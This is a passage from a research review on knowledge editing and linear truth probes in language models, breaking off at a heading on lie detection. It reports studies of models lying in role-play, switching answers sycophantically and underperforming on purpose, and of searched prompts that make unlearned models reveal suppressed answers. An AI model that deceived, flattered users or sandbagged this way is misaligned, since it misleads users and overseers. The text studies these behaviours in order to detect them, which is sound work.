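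Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle MLP layers as confirmation that facts are stored there, but that inference fails if ROME also succeeds in layers where tracing shows little effect. Tracing may still be right about how information flows, and ROME does work better on average at the last subject token, which tracing picked out. The experiments cover only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They also compare whole layers, so a method that locates smaller components might predict edit success better.

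### Facts that should change too

Someone who became convinced that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would change related beliefs too. For example, they would infer that the tower is in Italy and that most people in the country where it stands speak Italian. An edit changes only the link between the tower and its city. When asked which language most people speak in the tower's country, the edited model may still answer "French", either because it doesn't combine the new link with those from Rome to Italy and from Italy to Italian, or because it also associates the tower directly with France.

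Two older benchmarks test for this. RippleEdits (Cohen et al.) covers facts that follow from an edit, and MQuAKE (Zhong et al.) uses multi-step questions like the one above. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) cites RippleEdits as evidence that edits fail to spread to the facts they imply.

The simplest implication of a fact is its reverse. Meng and colleagues found that editing a model to place the Space Needle in another city doesn't change its answer about Seattle's landmark, and newer editors have barely improved on this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reports that published editors for left-to-right models gain less than three percentage points on BAKE, a benchmark with reversed questions.

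Their own editor does much better on masked diffusion models, which can attend to tokens on both sides. Given a single statement of the new fact, it raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream-7B. It does this by making what is in effect a second edit. The editor also hides the subject in the statement, searches for a value that makes the model predict the subject from the new object, and stores that value, so the models didn't infer the reverse themselves. An editor could cover any implication this way, but only if someone thought of it in advance.

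Failure on reversed questions is weaker evidence against edits than it looks. Guo, Mao and Guo argue that a left-to-right model recalls a fact from its subject and forms no matching representation at the object, because the subject's token can't depend on anything after it. If so, facts learned in ordinary training should have the same limitation, and an edit that works in only one direction may be as good as the fact it replaced. Multi-step questions are a fairer test when the unedited model could answer the same kind of question about the old fact.

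### When the old answer comes back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when the prompt has a certain kind of opening. For example, a model they edited to name a new US president completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but gave the old one when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

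They tried three kinds of opening: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one above. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer to prompts from CounterFact. On the plain prompts, all four methods had an efficacy between 94% and 100%.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
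| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET, a relative of MEMIT | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These percentages don't show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set only from cases where the old answer came back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (an older method that uses a second network to calculate the weight changes). But this selection can't explain why AlphaEdit and PMET did so badly with the first kind of opening, since neither was used to choose the cases.

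To find where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues copied activations from a run with the opening into a run without it. Copying early-layer activations at the last subject token made the new answer less probable, but still more probable than the old one. Copying later-layer activations at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one. This suggests that the opening weakens recall of the new fact in early layers and that something else supplies the old answer in later layers.

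Part of that source is a small number of attention heads in the later layers. When Xie and colleagues set these heads' outputs to zero in the model edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads are only part of the explanation. The result fits Geva and colleagues' finding that some attention heads store links between subjects and answers in their own weights, which an edit to an MLP matrix doesn't change.

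The heads might instead be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all these openings name or describe it. A model without a stored belief about the president could do the same after reading "Joe Biden" several times. Openings that repeated a third name would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the model then gave that name as often as it gave the old answer, the old fact needn't have survived the edit.

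Xie and colleagues' other experiment is less open to this objection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to stop answering questions about chosen topics, then searched automatically for text strings that made it answer again. Certain late attention heads were active in these cases too. Removing the most relevant tenth of the components in these heads' output matrices lowered the probability of the original answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. The experiment covered only 50 questions, but it suggests that training suppressed the answers without erasing them.

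### Ordinary questions and complete answers

Most editing studies compare the probabilities of two answers or check a model's output against a fixed string. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models under conditions closer to ordinary use. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. The edits correct a model's mistakes instead of inserting false facts. For example, one teaches a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

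After single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on questions the model had got wrong before. Earlier studies had reported about 96%. The new questions were only slightly harder, since scores on the older benchmarks also fell sharply under the new test, with the CounterFact average across three models falling from 96.5% to 55.7%.

Yang and colleagues found that four differences between the old and new tests explain the drop. The older tests used the same bare question for editing and testing. They used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for each matching token.

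Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", each name is one token, and the edited model would begin with "Albert". Teacher forcing counts that as an error, then supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next token. The model may then predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" correctly and score two out of three, even though it would not have produced the correct answer on its own.

The next table changes these conditions one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. It covers 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

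| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Let the model write its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Have another model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the answer end naturally | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change lowers every method's score the most, but it is the least informative about whether the new fact was stored. Some edited models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it. Others added something false, such as that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". These answers are bad, but they suggest that the edit damaged the model's writing, not that the model kept its old belief. ROME's 78.3% is therefore a better measure of what the model knows than its 55.6%.

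Yang and colleagues also tested three models by making 1,000 edits one after another. Average accuracy on the edited questions fell to 9.3%, and FT-M, which averaged 40.5%, accounted for most of that. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model. Other researchers had found the same collapse with repeated edits.

### Did the model's other knowledge survive?

Locality tests often cover facts that the model didn't know before the edit and so couldn't lose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard question-answering dataset in editing research. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers consistent with the dataset's for only about a third of them.

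The usual score on this dataset differs little between questions where the unedited model agreed with the dataset (40.6%) and those where it didn't (37.6%). The score uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each part of the expected answer after reading the parts before it. A model that has just read "Massachusetts" will tend to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. A stricter score requires the exact answer. The unedited model got 0.5% on it even on the questions where it agreed with the dataset, because a correct answer such as "MIT" counts as wrong.

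CounterFact's locality test compares the probabilities of only two answers, the old one and the one from the edit. The model passes if the old answer is more probable than the edit's answer, even if a third answer has become more probable than both.

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its earlier self. They take the k tokens that each version considers most likely to come next after an unrelated question, and calculate

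overlap = number of tokens on both lists / k

If the two lists of five share four tokens, the overlap is 0.8. With k = 1, the overlap measures only whether the most probable token has stayed the same.

The choice of locality measure changes which method appears to do less damage. After 2,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, the usual locality score was 45.3% for AlphaEdit and 43.3% for MEMIT, which suggests that AlphaEdit did slightly less damage. Both scores were higher than the unedited model's 38.6%, which makes little sense for a measure of preservation. But the most probable next token stayed the same on 32.6% of unrelated questions with AlphaEdit and 46.0% with MEMIT. The gap was smaller on CounterFact, where the figures were 71.2% for AlphaEdit and 76.8% for MEMIT.

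The overlap measure detects changes that the older scores miss, but it doesn't distinguish the ones that matter. If an edited model begins its answer with "The" instead of a name, its most probable token has changed, but it may not have forgotten anything. Liu, Xu and colleagues support the measure mainly by showing that it tracks the strength of the penalty editors use to protect other knowledge. This shows that the measure is sensitive to disturbance, which can occur without any loss of knowledge, and they acknowledge that the penalty doesn't fully determine locality. The actual damage is probably somewhere between what the older tests and the overlap measure indicate.

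### Better places and narrower edits

One reply to the critics is that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a fact, and that understanding the mechanism better would help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) takes this approach, analysing the model's circuits to find the components that look a fact up and aiming edits at them. Hase and colleagues tested cruder localisation methods on whole layers, so their results don't rule this approach out.

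The target could matter because of how models recall facts. In Geva and colleagues' account, early MLP layers recall facts about the subject, and attention later extracts the relevant one. An edit to the recall step would change what all the later components receive, while a later edit might leave the old fact available to any component that reads it earlier or by another route. If this is right, edits to the lookup mechanism should hold up better against openings like Xie and colleagues', and on reworded and multi-step questions. Success on the original prompt wouldn't be enough to show this, because edits nearly everywhere achieve it.

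Another reply concerns which inputs an edit applies to. An edit to someone's birthplace should affect every wording of a question about their birthplace and no question about their employer. Li, Xu and Xu call this the address problem, as distinct from the problem of what to write. ROME's formula determines an edit's reach only indirectly, through how much another input's key overlaps with the edited one. Their editor, ALOE, learns the reach from examples. For an input vector h, the edited layer returns

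output = Wh + Ug(h)

W is the original matrix, and the columns of U contain the new facts. The function g(h) has one gate for each edit, and each gate is exactly zero unless the direction of h is close to that edit's learned address. Li, Xu and Xu train the addresses to respond to rewordings of a fact but not to unrelated prompts or to other questions about the same subject.

The tests of ALOE covered three models and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each. Efficacy was 95.5% to 99.9%. The models' text on unrelated prompts almost never changed, with locality of 98.1% to 100%. AlphaEdit's locality on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 33% to 58%.

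ALOE often fails when a request is reworded, giving the new answer in only 21.7% to 47.2% of cases. In a sample of CounterFact edits to the Llama model, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests but only 0.06 for rewordings. AlphaEdit scored 81.3% on generalization with the same model and dataset, but it did much more damage elsewhere.

ALOE only partly answers the critics. It controls an edit's side effects very well, but it does so by leaving W unchanged. When the gate stays closed, the layer computes what it did before the edit. The new fact is an exception for certain inputs, and the old fact remains in place for all the others, which is quite close to what the critics say about edits in general.

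### What would the right revision be?

All these tests assume that there is a correct way for the rest of a model's answers to change after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), a later paper from Hase and others, questions that assumption. Editing researchers take their standard from the philosophy of belief revision, which is about how a rational person should adjust their beliefs on learning something new. The paper lists twelve open problems with applying this standard to language models. They concern the definition of the task, the benchmarks, and the assumption that models have beliefs to edit.

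The definition is a problem because researchers want to be able to make any edit, and some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, the Eiffel Tower went up in Paris for the 1889 World's Fair. If an edit places the tower in Rome, someone may have moved it, or the fair may have taken place in Rome. Both stories are consistent, but they put the fair in different cities.

Probability theory's rule for choosing between the stories is to keep the relative probabilities they had before the edit. If a model had given the first story a probability of 0.0004 and the second 0.0001, then after the edit they would have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring any other stories. The right answer about the fair therefore depends on the ratio between two probabilities that were both close to zero. Benchmark writers don't know those probabilities, and the model may not have stable ones.

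Some claims are also too vague to have clear consequences. The paper's example, taken from earlier editing work, is "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which could mean many things. The paper proposes testing edits in a partly synthetic setting, where researchers can define more formally what should follow from an edit.

The objection doesn't apply to every failure. Whichever story is true about the tower, a tower in Rome is in Italy, so a model that still places it in France has not been revised consistently. The standard is clearer still for corrections like those in QAEdit, because the real world already provides a consistent set of facts for the model to match. It is least clear for invented facts, which have been the usual test material since CounterFact.

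Success on the original prompt is weak evidence about what happened to the model's earlier knowledge. It shows that changing one part of the model was enough to produce a new answer, but not that the old fact was stored in that part or that it is gone. Success on reworded prompts, questions about implied facts and misleading prompts would make a real change of belief more likely. Even then, the model could have learned what to answer without representing the new claim as true, and testing that requires looking at its activations.

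## Is there one truth direction or many?

A truth probe is most useful on statements unlike those used to fit it. If a model has a single truth direction, a probe fitted to sentences about cities should also work on arithmetic, fiction and the model's own lies. If the model has many, a high score on a new kind of statement may be only weak evidence that the statement is true.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

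The failure of truth probes on sentences with "not" turns out to have a simple geometric explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activation at the end of a statement as a sum of three parts:

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one negated with "not". The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

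Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A difference-of-averages probe fitted only to plain statements learns the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which mixes t_G and t_P.

| Statement | Activation | Score along t_G | Score of the plain-statement probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 1 | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | 1 | −6 |
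| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 |

The probe classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. With this kind of probe, a true negated statement scores 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), so negated statements are classified correctly only when t_G is longer than t_P. If t_G were (2, 0) and t_P were (0, 1), the same procedure would classify all four statements correctly.

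Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six topics and their negations. When they left a topic out of the fit, t_G still separated that topic's true and false statements, both plain and negated, with an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC for t_P was near 1 on plain statements and near 0 on negated ones. They found a similar structure in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

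To count the dimensions, they removed the differences between topics, averaged the activations for true and false statements separately in each dataset, and applied principal component analysis. Two components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and lined up almost exactly with t_G and t_P. No clear third component appeared when they added German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or".

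After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it didn't work on other topics. They therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not t_P, presumably because the model treats them as neither plain nor negated.

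The general direction also worked outside simple facts. Bürger and colleagues had the model play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and sorted its replies by hand. A classifier based on t_G, fitted only to simple statements, was right on 93.8% of the 104 clear-cut lies and honest replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The model lied mostly when the scenario gave it an incentive to, so the classifier might have detected the incentive rather than the lie. However, it was right 82% of the time on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, though there were only six.

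### The balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues looked at one layer, but the relative importance of t_G and t_P depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P's share was declining.

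These figures fit the rule about lengths. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain city sentences were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated sentences was near 0 at layers 4 to 10. They began to work on negated sentences in the middle layers, where t_G catches up in length. The two-dimensional subspace at layer 12 therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing where a signal tied to wording gives way to one closer to truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B.

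The changeover happens at different depths in different models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that t_P still dominated at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. Vicidomini had chosen that layer using plain statements alone. High accuracy on plain statements is a poor reason to pick a layer, because it can be just as high where the direction still flips on negated statements.

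For simple facts, one truth direction works for both affirmative and negated statements in late enough layers, so negation is not a strong argument for many truth directions.

### Counting, arithmetic and being asked

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder while keeping the facts simple. One set of tasks uses statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Another uses equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

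Truth became readable in early layers for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", but only in later layers for arithmetic and counting. A probe trained on the counting task itself had an AUROC of about 1 for lists of two cities and about 0.8 for lists of three, with little further drop for four or five. A claim that exactly two of two cities are in France needs no counting, because checking each city separately is enough, so Poulis and colleagues attribute the difficulty to counting itself.

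Probes also transferred badly from easy to hard versions of a task. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists got 0.82. The second result shows that the information was present, but the first probe's direction didn't capture it. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

Transfer from arithmetic to facts was much better. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. This is hard to explain if every subject has its own truth direction, as is the transfer Marks and Tegmark found from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary.

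Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the model's answers, so their experiments can't show whether it could do the harder tasks. If Llama-3.1-8B can't work out three operations while reading an equation, there may be no judgment for a probe to find. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, which could affect the probes regardless of difficulty. The same difficulty boundary appeared in the three other Llama and Gemma models they tested, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters.

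Asking the model whether a statement is correct also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those from bare statements, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. The question also helped some probes transfer to simple facts. Average AUROC rose to 1.0 for probes trained on one operation and to 0.96 for those trained on two, which had transferred only weakly without it.

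Control prompts help to explain this. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Leaving out "Answer" but keeping the question gave directions close to those from bare statements. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence shifted the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer. The change therefore seems to need both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. Plausibly, the probe then picks up the "yes" or "no" the model is about to output, which would be represented similarly across tasks however the model reached it.

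### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* varies the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. Its main dataset, called FLEED, covers five kinds:

- Fictional: "Peter Pan can fly."
- Logical: "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c."
- Empirical: "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes."
- Ethical: a short description of an action, followed by "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong."
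- Definitional: "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles."

The researchers ran these five kinds of statement through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and fitted logistic regression probes to activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's response. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes transferred more selectively to earlier tests of insider trading, role-played lying and deliberate underperformance.

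Two further datasets did not fit the pattern. For sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice science question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a different option. If the model switched to the expert's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. The matching honest case used the same question and biography, but the expert preferred the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

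Some of these answers may not be lies. A person who hears a professor of physics disagree may sincerely change their mind, and a truth probe should not then classify the new answer as false. Llama changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when its original answer had been low-confidence or wrong. Transfer was just as poor when the researchers kept only cases where the original answer had been confident, or only those where it had been correct. This makes honest doubt a less likely explanation, but new evidence can also change a confident answer.

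In the expectation-inverted dataset, the researchers label true statements as lies. They prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement violates that expectation. Probes trained on ordinary truth again scored about 0.55 on this dataset. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth.

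That 0.28 partly reflects how the training data was labeled. If the labels were reversed, so that true statements counted as true, the same probe would point the opposite way and score 0.72. The probe had picked up a fair amount of literal truth but classified it as lying. The 0.55 is more informative because it shows that, under an instruction to be dishonest, the ordinary truth probes tracked neither literal truth regardless of context nor honesty in the researchers' sense. A probe that tracked the first would have scored near 0 on these labels, and one that tracked the second would have scored near 1.

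When the researchers trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that poor transfer shows only that training on one domain doesn't find a general direction, not that none exists. In their view, directions of every degree of generality coexist, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work on a single kind of statement.

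### Comparing probes by their scores

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. By this measure, most truth directions in the study looked unrelated, even for pairs of domains where transfer was nearly perfect. This happened because the variation in this data was concentrated in fewer than 100 dimensions, although each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 components. Large weights in the other dimensions can change the cosine without affecting a probe's scores.

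The remedy in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is to weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. For probes with weights a and b and test data with covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose probe a is (1, 5), probe b is (1, −5), and the data have a variance of 1 in the first component and 0.0001 in the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted similarity is (1 − 0.0025)/(1 + 0.0025), or 0.995. The probes give almost identical scores because the component on which they disagree barely varies across the data.

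Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted similarity is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is the correlation between the scores. This helps explain the close fit, because if one probe classifies the test data almost perfectly, another probe with closely correlated scores will classify it well too.

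The measure explains transfer but is not much use for forecasting it, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new domain, and training that probe requires the labels a forecast is meant to replace. It is mainly useful as a warning that a right angle between two truth directions may not mean they are unrelated. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine when they found that adding a question turned the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, so the real change may be smaller. Their transfer tests are better evidence. Performance dropped sharply at some layers when they applied probes trained on bare statements to statements with the question.

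### Removing directions one at a time

A probe can classify truth across domains even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose truth in one domain lies along (1, 0) and truth in another along (0, 1). A probe trained on either domain fails on the other, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both. That probe adds two unrelated signals, and the model may not represent their sum anywhere.

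To look for directions at both ends of the range, the researchers used erasure. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction v (scaled to length 1) from every activation x by computing

x − (v · x)v

and then trained a new probe on what was left. Repeating this gave several directions at right angles to each other, each of which worked across the domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They then removed further directions shared by groups of domains and trained a probe on each domain separately. The remaining directions classified their own domain well and were near chance on most others.

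This is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist, but weaker evidence for general ones, since each direction from the joint training could still be a combination of domain-specific directions, like (1, 1). If general directions exist, there is more than one, because the first few each worked after the previous ones had been removed.

Another test erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise truth in one domain, then retrained probes for the other domains. Each retrained probe was still perfect on its own domain but transferred to only some of the others, and which ones depended on the domain that had been erased. A simple model of overlapping subspaces, fitted to these results, assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains.

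Transfer between individual domains is better evidence of a shared truth direction than joint training is. A probe trained only on definitions cannot learn a separate direction for empirical facts, so its score of 0.99 on those facts must come from something the two domains have in common. No comparable transfer result supports including sycophantic lies under a general direction. The evidence for including them comes mostly from the joint probe, which was trained on labelled examples of sycophancy.

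### The general direction that doesn't help

To find out whether a model uses these directions when it answers questions, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B along them on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

change = [log P(correct) − log P(wrong)] with steering − [log P(correct) − log P(wrong)] without

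The domain-specific directions had an average effect of +0.05. The general direction had an effect of −0.07, and the sycophancy-specific direction was worse still. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 by about 0.93. Both effects were close to zero on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer and largest where it was already confident of the right one, so steering adjusted the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes. With effects this small, a comparison with random directions of the same length would be important.

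The sum-of-signals account would explain why a direction that detects well steers badly. Pushing along (1, 1) moves the factual signal, but it also moves the sycophancy signal, and there is no reason to expect that to improve an answer about a date or a name. The researchers suggest something similar and note that the test favoured directions from factual datasets. The result is therefore evidence against using this general direction to control factual answers, but it does little to show whether a narrower direction shared by all factual statements would work.

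Such a direction does have a strong effect when the task is to label statements TRUE or FALSE. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took the difference of averages over five factual datasets and used it to reverse the labels that Llama-3.1-8B gave to statements from a sixth. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete confidence in the opposite label, the effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.83. Marks and Tegmark had obtained similar results with LLaMA-2.

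The two experiments are compatible because labelling a statement and producing a fact are different tasks. Du and colleagues also took their direction from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its label. Their intervention may have partly shifted the model's choice between the words TRUE and FALSE, which it doesn't need to make when it names a city.

### What post-training changes

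Most models in use have gone through post-training. This turns a base model, which is trained only to predict text, into an assistant. Du and colleagues found that the factual truth direction was very similar in base Llama-3.1-8B, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and the finished Instruct model. A probe from the base model worked on the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own probe, with accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher across six datasets. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it with its own. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

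Du and colleagues' method could detect a change when there was one. The refusal direction, which controls whether a model refuses a request, differed greatly between the base and finished models. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made that model refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies less well in the chat versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models than in the base versions. Their AUROC was 0.74 in both base models, but 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B chat model. The weighted similarity between the probes was also lower in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the similarity fell only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly, so that result depends on how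 they fitted the probes.

These findings are compatible, since Du and colleagues tested only factual statements. Post-training could leave the direction for statements like "Paris is in France" unchanged while altering how the model represents agreement with a user. The spectrum hypothesis paper suggests that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The shift could equally be a result of the sycophancy, or of training on conversations in general. The base models' score of 0.74 was already too low for a dependable detector, and post-training lowered it further.

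### Facts the model doesn't know

The number of directions may also depend on how well a model knows the facts. Vicidomini tested this on 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. He took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, and found the main direction of these differences. Finding this direction doesn't require knowing which sentence in each pair is true, although deciding which end means "true" does. He then compared it with a full linear probe. If the probe does much better, the activations contain information about truth that the single direction misses.

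In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, and the probe had 0.989. On CounterFact, where the model completed only 32% of a sample of facts correctly, the axis had 0.792 and the probe had 0.854. The gap between them was therefore only slightly larger on CounterFact (0.062) than on the common facts (0.051). On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the gap was 0.203, so combining different kinds of material widened it far more than using obscure facts did.

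Vicidomini claims that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. His CounterFact results only partly support this.

| Model | Facts completed correctly | Axis | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-trained | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
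| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-trained | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite, 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite, 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

The Llama models follow the pattern, and the Qwen models mostly do, but the Granite and Gemma models don't. The Granite model that knows more has a slightly larger gap, and the Gemma model with the slightly lower score has almost no gap. A wider gap may also reflect a worse estimate of the same truth direction, rather than truth occupying more dimensions. When a model doesn't know a fact, the difference between the two activations contains less information about truth and more about other things, which can make the main direction of the differences a less accurate estimate.

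The choice of token can make truth look one-dimensional when it isn't. When Vicidomini read activations at the answer word instead of the full stop, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. He attributes the drop to the axis capturing that word's identity.

### What would settle it

For simple factual statements, the evidence favours a largely shared truth direction, provided that the probe is trained on a suitable layer and its training data include negations. The evidence doesn't favour a single direction for everything researchers call truth or honesty. Joint training does find broad directions, but it is still unclear whether the model represents them or the probe is just computing a weighted sum of separate signals.

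Testing probes on domains left out of their training would help show whether there is one truth direction or many. For example, researchers could train a probe on every domain except sycophancy, then test it on sycophantic answers. The probe should still work if it uses a general signal, but fail if it combines separate signals for each domain, because its training would not have included the one for sycophancy. Researchers could repeat the test leaving out each domain in turn, and at every layer, to rule out a poor choice of layer as the cause of a failure.

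Steering would have to pass the same test. A single direction found in some domains should change both the labels a model gives and the facts it writes in other domains, and should do so more than a random direction does. If it changed only the labels, it might control only whether the model writes the word TRUE.

For the harder tasks, researchers also need to check whether the model itself can do them. If the model can tell whether a three-operation equation is correct but the probe can't, the probe has missed a judgment the model made. If neither can, the probe's failure isn't evidence of a second kind of truth. Sycophancy needs a similar check. Researchers can repeat the question, leaving the expert's opinion in the prompt and giving the model a strong reason to be accurate. If the model returns to its original answer, it was probably lying when it switched. If it keeps the expert's answer,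 its belief may have changed.

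## Does the signal show what a model believes when it lies?

A signal that isolates what a model believes should stay the same when the model writes the opposite, so lies are a good test. Most recent work defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as whatever it asserts consistently when it has no reason to lie. Under this definition, a sincere mistake isn't a lie, and a lie doesn't require an intention to mislead.

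When a model lies, its activations might contain a sign that it is lying, or they might contain the answer the model represents as true, which researchers could compare with the answer it gave. Most detectors test for a sign of lying.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

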